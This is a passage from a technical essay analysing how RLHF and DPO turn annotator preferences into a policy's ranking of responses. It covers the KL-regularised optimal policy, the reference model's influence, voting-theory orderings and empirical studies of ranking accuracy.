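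If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt without ties, the labels can't contain a cycle. The Condorcet winner is that person's favourite, and the theorem guarantees only that reward learning reproduces one annotator's order. That is reasonable to want from a reward model, but it tells us little about how RLHF combines the views of people who disagree. Disagreement enters when the model generalises across prompts that different people judged, which the theorem doesn't cover because it treats each prompt separately.

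The assumption is harder to satisfy when different annotators judge different pairs, because having only one label per pair can create cycles that the population's preferences don't contain. In the colour example, this happened in 24% of the datasets with one randomly chosen annotator per pair. Collecting more votes on each pair would make these cycles rarer.

Some developers do collect several votes on each pair, but Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use the majority's choice as the label. Unless a vote is evenly split, each pair then has a single label of 0 or 1 again, so by the same counting argument, the best rewards without a penalty are either infinite or tied. Developers who keep the individual votes can get finite, strict rewards, but these follow the Borda order, which can put the Condorcet winner second.

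A language model that judges each pair separately may be the closest match to the assumption. It can easily give every pair one label, and its answers need not be transitive. The theorem then implies that a response that beats all the others will get the highest reward. But the recovered preferences are the judge's, and whether they match people's preferences has to be tested separately.

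## Does the policy keep the reward model's ranking?

The policy keeps the reward model's ranking only under certain conditions, because the policy also depends on the reference model. The training objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate when the order changes.

### The optimal policy

Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. The last stage of RLHF maximises E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the best possible policy is

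π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a derivation that needs no calculus. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

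r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

If we put the right side in place of r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so only π* maximizes the objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The argument requires Z to be finite, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes, and Z is finite if the rewards have an upper limit.

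### When the order changes

Z cancels when we compare two responses. The optimal policy therefore ranks y above y′ exactly when

r(y) − r(y′) > β · log(π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y)).

If the reference model gives y at least as much probability as y′, the policy ranks y above y′ whenever y has the higher reward. If the reference model gives y′ more probability, y's lead in reward has to exceed a threshold that grows with β. Both cases follow because the policy ranks responses by r(y) + β · log π_ref(y). In voting terms, the reference model acts as an extra voter with weight β, whose scores are its log-probabilities (own derivation).

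In the colour example with equal sampling, the rewards were about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Suppose the reference model gives red a probability of 0.2 and blue and green 0.4 each. The optimal policies are then as follows (own derivation, using unrounded rewards):

| β | Red | Blue | Green | Policy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.34 | blue, green, red |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.15 | blue, red, green |
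| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 | blue, red, green |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.001 | red, blue, green |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0000004 | red, blue, green |

Red starts at half the probability of each of the others, so its log probability starts log 2, or 0.69, below theirs. It passes green when β falls below about 2.23 and blue when β falls below about 0.44. The policy ranking matches the reward ranking only after red has passed both.

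Blue is the Condorcet winner, so a stronger penalty puts the majority's choice first here, but only because the reference model happens to give blue a higher probability than red. If the reference model had given red 0.4 and blue 0.2, red would come first at every β.

The reference model can also affect the ranking earlier, when developers use it to generate the responses that annotators compare. If developers sampled the colours with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 instead of equally often, the rewards would be about 1.32, 0.87 and 0. Red would then pass blue at a β of about 0.65 (own derivation).

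### How small β has to be

Let w be the response with the highest reward. It is also the most probable response if β is smaller than

(r(w) − r(y)) / log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(w))

for every response y that the reference model finds more probable than w. There are only finitely many such responses, as explained earlier, so if no other response shares the highest reward, some positive β always keeps the winner, even among infinitely many texts (own derivation).

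This confirms Xiao and colleagues' informal argument about the winner and supplies the threshold they omit. A β that preserves the winner may still change the rest of the order. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0.9 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The first response is the most probable at any β, but the second is more probable than the third only if β is below 0.1/log 4, or about 0.07.

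A small enough β preserves the whole order of a finite list with no tied rewards. We only need to check neighbouring responses in the reward ranking, because if every neighbouring pair is in the right order, so is every other pair. Xiao and colleagues could have used this argument to extend their claim from the winner to the full ranking of their n responses.

The claim can't hold for all texts of unlimited length. Any policy can give only finitely many texts a higher probability than a given text. But infinitely many texts are better than a reply of random letters, and a sensible reward model would score them all higher, so no value of β preserves the reward order (own derivation).

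A length limit makes the list of possible responses finite again, but the β required to keep the reward model's ranking may be very small. Suppose a good answer has 500 tokens and a poor one has five, and the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.8 on average. The poor answer's log-probability is higher by about 110. With β = 0.1, the good answer's reward must be about 11 higher for the policy to rank it above the poor one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would choose the good answer 99.998% of the time if the rewards differed by that much.

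Ranking answers by the total probability of their wordings removes most of this difficulty. If all the wordings of an answer have the same reward, the condition for two answers to change places still holds, using each answer's total reference probability instead of a single text's. If the rewards differ, the answer's total reference probability is multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over its wordings, weighted by their reference probabilities (own derivation). When β is small, the wordings with the highest rewards dominate this average.

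"Small" also has no fixed meaning, because multiplying the rewards and β by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out. This is a particular problem in Xiao and colleagues' main case, where each pair has one label, because the size of the reward gaps can then depend on when training stops or on an added penalty. In the colour example with majority labels and the reference model above, reducing that penalty from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.01 would raise the β at which red passes green from about 2.5 to 4.9, with the same annotator labels (own derivation).

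### Equal rewards and no penalty

When two responses have equal rewards, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so if the reference model gives one response 100 times the probability of the other, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* identifies equal rewards and a weak penalty as two common settings in which the objective favours policies that concentrate their probability.

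In a symmetric majority cycle, all three responses get the same reward, so training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference model gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the optimal policy for these three candidates has the same probabilities. The policy therefore ranks them strictly, but the ranking comes from the reference model rather than the annotators' comparisons.

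This limits Xiao and colleagues' result that reward learning satisfies preference equivalence, which here requires each response to have a probability of one third. They compute the probabilities by applying softmax directly to the rewards, but a policy trained with the usual penalty gives each response one third only if the reference model already assigns them equal probabilities.

Removing the penalty would remove the reference model's influence, but it would also remove most of the ranking. With β = 0, the objective is just the average reward, and the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. The other responses all have probability zero, so they are tied, as they are under greedy decoding. If several responses share the highest reward, the objective doesn't determine how to divide the probability among them.

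*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any positive β, by contrast, the optimal policy gives a positive probability to every response that the reference model can produce. Two responses with different rewards are equally probable at no more than one value of β, which is 0.44 for red and blue (own derivation). The penalty therefore makes a full ranking possible, but it also allows the reference model to change that ranking. A very small β reduces this influence, but it makes lower-ranked responses so rare that their order has little practical meaning. At β = 0.1, users in the colour example would see green about once in 2.8 million requests.

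### Ranking by the change in probability

We can't infer anything certain about the annotators from the policy ranking alone. For any finite rewards, any β and any policy q with positive probabilities, we can make q the optimal policy by setting the reference model π_ref(y) proportional to q(y) · exp(−r(y)/β) (own derivation). To recover the reward ranking from the policy, we therefore need to know the reference model too.

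With both models, the calculation is simple. Dividing the formula for the optimal policy by π_ref(y) gives

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This ratio rises with the reward at every positive β, so sorting responses by it gives the reward ranking. In the colour example with β = 1, the ratios are 1.72 for red, 1.27 for blue and 0.37 for green. Red's probability has grown by the largest factor, although blue is the most probable colour.

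Halpern and colleagues combine this result with the Borda theorem. If the reward model and the policy are both optimal, one response has a higher ratio than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The ratio is therefore a better candidate for "the annotators' ranking" than the policy's probabilities are. But like the Borda count, it puts red above blue although a majority prefers blue. If developers use majority labels instead, the ratio follows the Copeland order.

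When responses are ranked by this ratio, splitting an answer into more wordings doesn't lower its rank. If ten wordings of "yes" have equal rewards, each has the same ratio, and the ratio of their total probabilities is also the same. Long texts aren't at a disadvantage either, because both models' probabilities fall with length and the effect cancels (own derivation). But if the reward model prefers long texts or treats two wordings differently, the ratio reproduces that preference.

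The ratio ranking does have ties when rewards are equal. In the symmetric cycle, all three ratios are 1, which correctly represents the annotators' lack of an overall preference, whereas the policy's probabilities simply match the reference model's. But the ratio doesn't measure how often users see a response. If a response's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its ratio is 1,000, yet almost nobody will see it.

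A policy can improve even if its ranking disagrees with the rewards. In the colour example, training with β = 1 raises the average reward from about 0.81 to 1.16, although blue stays above red. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that if the learned rewards order responses in the same way as the true rewards, the optimal policy has at least as high an average true reward as the reference model. This is because training then raises the probability of better responses relative to worse ones. Developers who want a better policy rather than a faithful ranking may have no reason to object when the reference model changes the order.

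### When only the order of the rewards is known

Voting rules such as Borda and Copeland produce a ranking, but the optimal policy also depends on the size of the reward gaps. Suppose we keep the same reference model and β = 1, but raise red's reward from 1.55 to 3. The reward order is still red, blue, green, but red is now the most probable response, with a probability of about 0.69.

*The Sign Estimator* gives a condition under which the size of the reward gaps doesn't affect the policy's order. It calls two reward functions ordinally consistent if they order every pair of responses the same way. If the reference model also has this order, both reward functions lead to policies with the same order. This follows from the condition for changing places, because when y has both a higher reward and a higher reference probability than y′, no β can put y′ first.

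The condition is demanding because the reference model must have the right ranking before preference training starts. Training then shifts probability toward the better responses without changing their order. The condition is also hard to relax, because the reward order alone can't guarantee the policy's order unless the reference model already has the same order. If the reference model puts even one pair in the wrong order, we can shrink all the reward gaps by the same factor until the policy keeps that pair in the wrong order too (own derivation).

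The exception is a policy trained without a penalty. *The Sign Estimator* notes that any two reward functions that rank responses the same way then have the same optimal policies, because those policies depend only on which response is best.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues use the ratio to train a policy without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces r(y) in the Bradley–Terry model with β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. The second part is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. This matters in practice because Z is a sum over every possible response and is very expensive to estimate. For a comparison in which the annotator chose y⁺ over y⁻, the remaining loss is

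−log σ(β · log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the ordinary reward-model loss with β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. They prove that it can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, if the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

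DPO therefore has the same solution as RLHF if both use the same comparisons, the best-fitting rewards are finite and optimisation is exact. The Borda theorem also applies to DPO, but to the order of the implicit rewards instead of the policy's probabilities (own derivation). A DPO model is "secretly a reward model", in the words of the paper's subtitle, only when its probabilities are compared with those of its reference model.

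The loss doesn't require the response the annotator preferred, y⁺, to become more probable than the rejected one, y⁻. Suppose the reference model gives y⁺ a probability of 0.2 and y⁻ 0.4, and training changes these to 0.3 and 0.35. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.5 and 0.875, so the implicit reward is already higher for y⁺, although the policy still produces y⁻ more often.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. In the colour example, as the table above shows, red ranks first at 0.1 and blue at 0.5, even though the annotators, the comparisons and the order of the implicit rewards are the same. An ordinary choice of β can therefore determine which response ranks first, though this example doesn't show that their summarisation model ranked anything wrongly.

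DPO behaves differently when each pair has one label and the labels contain no cycle. The loss then has no finite minimum, so training can keep reducing it by widening the gaps between implicit rewards. This drives the probability of each losing response towards zero relative to the response that beat it, whatever β is. Given enough training, the policy order would match the labels even if the reference model had the opposite order (own derivation). RLHF with a fixed, finite reward model doesn't do this, because the penalty stops the policy at π*.

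We can calculate an implicit reward for any pair of language models, including models that nobody trained on comparisons, so an implicit reward isn't by itself evidence of a preference. At the start of DPO the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so every implicit reward is zero and all responses tie. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that the implicit reward in its own DPO-like method changes as the policy trains, so the formula doesn't mean that training maximised some fixed reward. The implicit reward represents the annotators' preferences only as far as training has fitted the policy to their comparisons.

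### How far real training departs from the optimum

The formula for π* assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses to each prompt. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so changing one response's probability also changes others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation as one approximate way to maximise the objective and lists several difficulties, including sampling and working out which tokens led to the reward (credit assignment).

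Calculating the penalty token by token is a smaller concern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that programs often estimate the penalty from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each sampled token, and add the reward at the end of the response. These differences add up to log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the whole response, so the average penalty matches the formula, although an estimate from a limited number of samples is noisy.

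Sampling matters more for the lower places in the ranking. A text with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁹ will almost certainly never appear during training, so its final probability depends on how the network generalises from other texts. The formula is therefore more accurate for a few common responses than for the ranking of all possible texts.

A nearly optimal policy can put even common responses in the wrong order. A policy's shortfall from the maximum of the objective is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). In the colour example with β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives red a probability of 0.70 and blue 0.30, but a policy that gives them equal probabilities can fall short by only about 0.017. The improvement from the reference model to the optimum is about 0.49, so a training run could achieve more than 96% of it without putting red ahead of blue (own derivation).

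Such errors can also change the ratio ranking. Suppose training leaves each response's log(π/π_ref) within 1 of its ideal value. The ratio is then certain to order two responses correctly only if their rewards differ by more than 2β. This requires the reward model to predict a majority above 55% at β = 0.1, and above 88% at β = 1 (own derivation). A smaller β may not make the ranking more accurate, because the policy has to move further from the reference model, which may increase the errors.

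Developers with access to the reward model can measure this departure. If the policy is optimal, r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response to a prompt. The more this value varies among sampled responses, the less reliable the formula is for that prompt (own derivation).

Some algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), have a different target. GRPO scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the policies it settles on also rescale the reference model's probabilities in favour of more rewarding answers, but not by the exponential factor in π*. The thresholds calculated above therefore don't apply. The paper adds that with practical penalty weights, such as the default of 0.04 in Hugging Face's TRL library, the rewards may largely determine the result.

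With a weak KL penalty or none, how long training lasts matters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the maximisation of average reward itself, and argues that developers have to tune the KL penalty carefully to resist it. A run that stops early won't have collapsed to a single outcome, so its policy still ranks the responses below first place.

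Stopping training early can act like a penalty. In an idealised algorithm, each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η · r(y)), for a small step size η, and rescales the results to add up to 1. After t steps, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(tη · r(y)), which is the formula for π* with β = 1/(tη). In the colour example with η = 0.1, blue leads for the first 22 steps and red leads from the 23rd (own derivation). Real algorithms don't follow this path exactly, but the example shows that a policy's ranking can depend on when developers stop training, even if they never apply a penalty.

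## Do trained models rank responses as their preference data do?

Real training stops short of the optimal policy, so only measurement can show whether a model's ranking matches its annotators' choices. The simplest test is to take pairs of responses that people have compared and find the share in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this share the ranking accuracy.

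Chen and colleagues mainly score a response by its raw probability as a whole, π(y|x). They also report a length-normalised score, the average log-probability per token. Others measure "reward accuracy" with the ratio π/π_ref, but they prefer π because users receive responses sampled from π.

They give results for 14 open models with up to about 7 billion parameters, on six preference datasets, using random samples of 1,000 examples. One of the models, Zephyr 7B, appears both before and after DPO:

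| Dataset | Raw, before | Raw, after | Normalised, before | Normalised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (chatbot dialogues), test set | 46.2% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit), test set | 23.5% | 23.4% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Alpaca Farm, validation set | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 78.9% | 79.6% | 94.3% | 95.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. With 1,000 pairs, each figure near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so changes this small could be chance. The other preference-tuned models (Tulu 2 DPO, Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT) also scored below 60% on most datasets. On UltraFeedback, a model has to put four responses in the right order. Guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time, while the four tuned models succeeded between 1.2% and 1.8% of the time when responses were ranked by raw probability.

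### What a low score can mean

A low score has three possible explanations. The model may not have learned the annotators' ranking, the reference model's influence may outweigh what was learned in training, or the annotators may disagree so much that no ranking fits all their labels.

Disagreement among labellers limits the accuracy of every model. Suppose a randomly chosen person from the five-person colour profile labels each test pair. The order blue, red, green agrees with every majority, but it matches only 73% of the labels on average. The Borda order (red, blue, green) matches 67% (own derivation). A score of 60% can therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

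However, noisy labels pull a score towards 50%, so they don't explain why the raw scores are below that, at 23% to 46%. Length is the obvious candidate. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are often longer, which lowers their raw probability. Normalising for length brings most of the scores close to 50%.

To estimate how much of the shortfall comes from the reference model, Chen and colleagues calculate an idealised ranking accuracy, the score a perfectly trained policy would get. If a share α of annotators prefers y⁺ to y⁻ and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimal policy satisfies

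π*(y⁺)/π*(y⁻) = π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻) · (α/(1−α))^(1/β).

They apply this formula to Alpaca Farm, which has four votes for each pair, at five values of β from 0.01 to 10. For Tulu 2 DPO, the idealised raw accuracy ranges from 91% to 100%, while the measured accuracy is 42%. They report gaps of 19 to 59 points between measured and median idealised accuracy across the four tuned models.

These idealised figures look too high (own derivation). Chen and colleagues replace a vote share of zero with 0.001, so at β = 10 even a unanimous vote multiplies the ratio by only 1000^(1/10), or about 2. One extra token with a probability of one half would cancel that. Most whole responses differ in probability by far more than a factor of two, so this factor would leave most pairs in the same order. Reference models order only about 40% of these pairs correctly by raw probability, so the formula should give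 a value much closer to 40% than to 91%.

The length-normalised version has a different problem. It normalises the reference probabilities in the formula but not the factor for the votes. Normalising the optimal policy would also divide the effect of the votes by the response's length. Neither problem affects the measured accuracies, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Why DPO seldom reverses a pair

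A finished model may also score badly because it learned from different annotators. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each, and tested the models on their training pairs.

In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. But when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

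Their explanation starts from the reference model's lead for the wrong response, c = log(π_ref(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁺)). They prove that the policy orders the pair correctly if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most

−log σ(βc).

The loss on every pair starts at log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.644 to reverse a lead of 1 nat for the dispreferred response, to 0.313 for a lead of 10, and to 0.007 for a lead of 50 (own derivation). A lead of 50 can arise if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 0.5 nats. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn were substantially longer.

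For most of the wrongly ordered pairs, training raised the probability of the response annotators preferred relative to the other response, but not enough to reverse the reference model's ordering.

Two of the explanations combine here. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so in principle enough DPO training would reverse every wrongly ordered pair. The reference model's lead survives because developers stop training before that happens, as the loss on held-out data starts to rise.

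Chen and colleagues also trained versions of Pythia with a weaker or stronger reference term by multiplying c by a factor γ between 0 and 2. They measured each model's ranking accuracy and its win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its responses to a baseline's. Accuracy and win rate rose together while a model stayed close to the reference model. As the model moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. A model can therefore rank the training pairs better while writing worse responses, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

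These training experiments used only DPO and one dataset. For RLHF with a separate reward model, the paper reports scores for finished models but no comparable record of which pairs of responses changed order during training.

### Telling the explanations apart

The same pair can be tested with more than one score. This table shows how to interpret a pair that the policy orders against its label (own derivation):

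| Explanation | Evidence for it | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training failed to learn the order | π/π_ref also contradicts a clear majority, even on training pairs | Train longer, or train more of the model's parameters |
| The reference model outweighs the reward | π/π_ref agrees with the majority but π doesn't | Reduce β or γ |
| Annotators disagree | Repeated votes are nearly even, or majorities form a cycle | Collect more votes on each pair |

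If π/π_ref agrees with the majority, the vote shares can also show whether training was incomplete. When Bradley–Terry rewards fit the votes exactly, the optimal policy's margin in β · log(π/π_ref) equals log(α/(1−α)). A smaller margin means training stopped early or something limited the model. An equal margin means the policy is optimal for the objective, and the penalty itself preserves the wrong order. One label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because a single vote doesn't reveal α.

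More comparisons don't always determine the right order of responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are at least two types of user, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from comparisons that don't identify the annotators.

For example, suppose everyone in one population assigns y₁ a reward 0.35 higher than y₂. In another population, 80% assign y₁ a reward 1 higher than y₂, and the other 20% assign y₂ a reward 5 higher than y₁. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y₁ wins about 59% of comparisons in both populations, so their labels look the same. But y₁ has the higher average reward in the first population and y₂ in the second (own derivation). Ranking accuracy measures agreement with the labels, so it can't show which response people value more on average.

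### When the policy cannot express the order

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case in which DPO learns to rank responses in the wrong order even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reference model gives all responses equal probability, so the error can't come from disagreement among annotators or from the reference model's starting probabilities.

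Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can make y₁ more probable than y₃ only by making y₂ less probable. If nearly all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO raises θ to fit them, and y₂, the best response, falls to last place. With β = 10, the probabilities are approximately as follows (own derivation):

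| Policy | y₁ (reward 2) | y₂ (reward 3) | y₃ (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.97 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.02 |

The reference model is uniform here, so the order of π/π_ref is wrong too. RLHF does better with the same one-parameter policy because its objective depends on the reward of every response the policy can produce, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the recorded comparisons. DPO reverses y₁ and y₂ only if the data contain more than about 3.6 times as many comparisons between y₁ and y₃ as between each of the other pairs. With equal numbers, DPO puts y₂ first (own derivation).

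A language model has billions of parameters, so the example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. Gopalan and colleagues do test a remedy, AuxDPO, on three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. It adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward, which can absorb preferences that the policy is unable to express. They measure how often the chosen response has a higher log-probability than the rejected one, and report the percentage change from the model before training:

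| Model and test | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained and tested on RewardBench 2 | +56% | +67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback, tested on RewardBench 2 | +14% | +32% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on UltraFeedback, tested on RewardBench 2 | −8% | +18% |

These are relative changes, so we can't work out from them what share of pairs ended up in the right order. But they show that DPO can considerably improve the ranking by probability when the training and test pairs come from the same dataset. Llama 3.1 8B also improved by 57% on MMLU-Pro, where each pair contrasts a correct exam answer with a wrong one. Such pairs leave little room for disagreement, and if the answers are short, the reference model's lead is probably small too. This may explain why the results differ from Chen and colleagues' results on chatbot dialogues.

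Accuracy also tended to rise when Gopalan and colleagues trained a larger fraction of the model's parameters, with smaller gains once that fraction passed 75%. This fits their explanation that the policy lacks flexibility, although training more parameters may also make the loss easier to reduce.

### The right pair order, but a different winner

A policy can order every training pair correctly and still rank a response outside those pairs first. DPO's loss falls as the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, even if both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred responses' log-probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

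They demonstrate it by using DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred and dispreferred responses are each one token. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
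|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

In the first row, probability moved between wordings of one answer, so the answer may have lost little in total. The other rows are more serious because tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. Suppose "Never" falls from 0.10 to 0.0001 while "No" falls from 0.85 to 0.01. "No" is now 100 times as probable as "Never", up from 8.5 times. Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy on this pair are therefore both perfect, even though "Yes" could now have a probability of 0.9 (own derivation).

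Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the similarity of the two responses. A model scores each token by comparing its hidden state with that token's output vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between their output vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels most of what the two words have in common, and any other token whose vector points in the direction of the difference gains probability.

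The effect can also make a model less safe. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing training pairs whose two responses had very similar hidden states prevented the drop.

Detecting displacement requires checking responses outside the labelled pairs, for example by sampling from the model. This limits pairwise accuracy as evidence for a policy ranking, because only a few of the candidates in the ranking are labelled.

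### Ranking by the change in probability

In theory, sorting responses by π/π_ref removes the reference model's influence and recovers the order of the rewards. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this ranking carries over to responses that weren't in the training data. It compares the ranking with that of an ordinary reward model, which computes a score from the final hidden state. Both models start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons with the same loss.

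A controlled experiment used four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree to train four language models to prefer agreement. Both types of reward model ordered the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models still scored 100%, but the ranking by π/π_ref was right only about 2% of the time, usually placing paraphrases of the preferred answer below paraphrases of the rejected one.

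The reversal is possible because next-token probabilities must add up to 1. Making one word for agreement more probable takes probability from other words that could fill the same place, including its synonyms. An ordinary reward model has no such constraint and can give similar scores to texts with similar hidden states.

The contrast was less extreme with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. The ordinary reward models had the higher accuracy more often than the ranking by π/π_ref, both on these versions and on the original test set. On mathematics and code, the ranking by π/π_ref did as well or better. In practice, this ranking therefore depends more on wording than the formula for the optimal policy suggests.

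### What a model generates and what it judges correct

A model can rank correct responses above incorrect ones by π/π_ref without being able to produce a correct one. Razin, Lin and colleagues show this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. After training on correct and incorrect routes, a 1-billion-parameter model distinguished them by π/π_ref with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but none of the routes it generated were correct.

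They prove that these results are compatible. A policy can give every correct response an implicit reward at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If correct responses start with a total probability of one in a billion, they can end with about one in 45,000 (own derivation), so a user would still almost never see one.

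Another way to score an answer is to show the model the question and the proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability of "Yes". This is a new prompt, so the probability belongs to a different distribution from the one that generates answers. The definition of a policy doesn't require the two to agree.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measure the generator-validator gap, the difference between how a model scores answers when generating them and when judging them. Earlier work compared a model's chosen answer with its verdict on that answer. Rodriguez and colleagues require the two scores to correlate across the whole set of candidate answers. They find a large gap in question answering, tasks about word meaning and next-word prediction. Their ranking-based training method narrows it by 31.8% on average.

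We should expect some of this gap even from a model that makes no mistakes (own derivation). Asked to name a bird, a model might generate "robin" 20% of the time and "ostrich" 0.5% of the time, yet assign each a 99% probability of being correct. The generation probabilities of all the correct answers must sum to 1, and they also reflect how common each answer is. The probabilities of being correct don't have to sum to 1, so they can be equal even when the generation probabilities differ by a factor of 40.

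A model's output when asked which of two responses is better is weak evidence of how its policy ranks them. It might select a careful 300-word answer over a one-line reply, yet give the one-line reply a far higher probability under the original prompt. To find the policy ranking, an evaluator has to compute both responses' probabilities under that prompt.

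## Should the policy be read as a ranking, a winner or a lottery?

Given a policy's probabilities, we can rank the responses from most to least probable, pick the most probable one as the winner, or keep all the probabilities and treat the policy as a lottery. All three readings are legitimate, but they keep different amounts of information. Which one is useful depends on how people use the model.

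### What people do with the output

A chatbot normally answers a question with one response drawn at random. Temperature and cut-offs change the probabilities, but the result is still a lottery. A user who asks once can't tell whether everybody else got the same answer, but a company that answers the same prompt thousands of times can, because a response with a probability of 0.3 goes to about 30% of users.

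A lottery is therefore less strange here than in politics, where a country that drew its president at random would keep the result of one draw for years. Xiao and colleagues say in a footnote that voting theorists usually treat the probabilities as each candidate's chance of winning, and that their own setting differs. The mathematical object is the same in both settings, a function from preference profiles to distributions, but here a probability is interpreted as a share of many outcomes rather than the chance of a single one.

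When a model is decoded greedily, its policy should be read as a winner. Apart from numerical noise, greedy decoding returns the same text for a prompt every time, so small changes in the other texts' probabilities make no difference to users. The winner is the text that greedy decoding finds, which may not be the most probable one.

A ranking matters when software scores a list of candidates and sorts them, for example to choose an option in a multiple-choice test or to show an editor the best three of ten drafts. A ranking is also easy to check against preference data, because each comparison ranks two responses. But a developer who needs a sorted list can sort by the reward model's scores instead, which, unlike π, don't automatically penalise long texts.

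In ordinary chat, the policy is therefore best read as a lottery. This doesn't settle which lottery the annotators' preferences should produce, or whether the order of its probabilities means anything.

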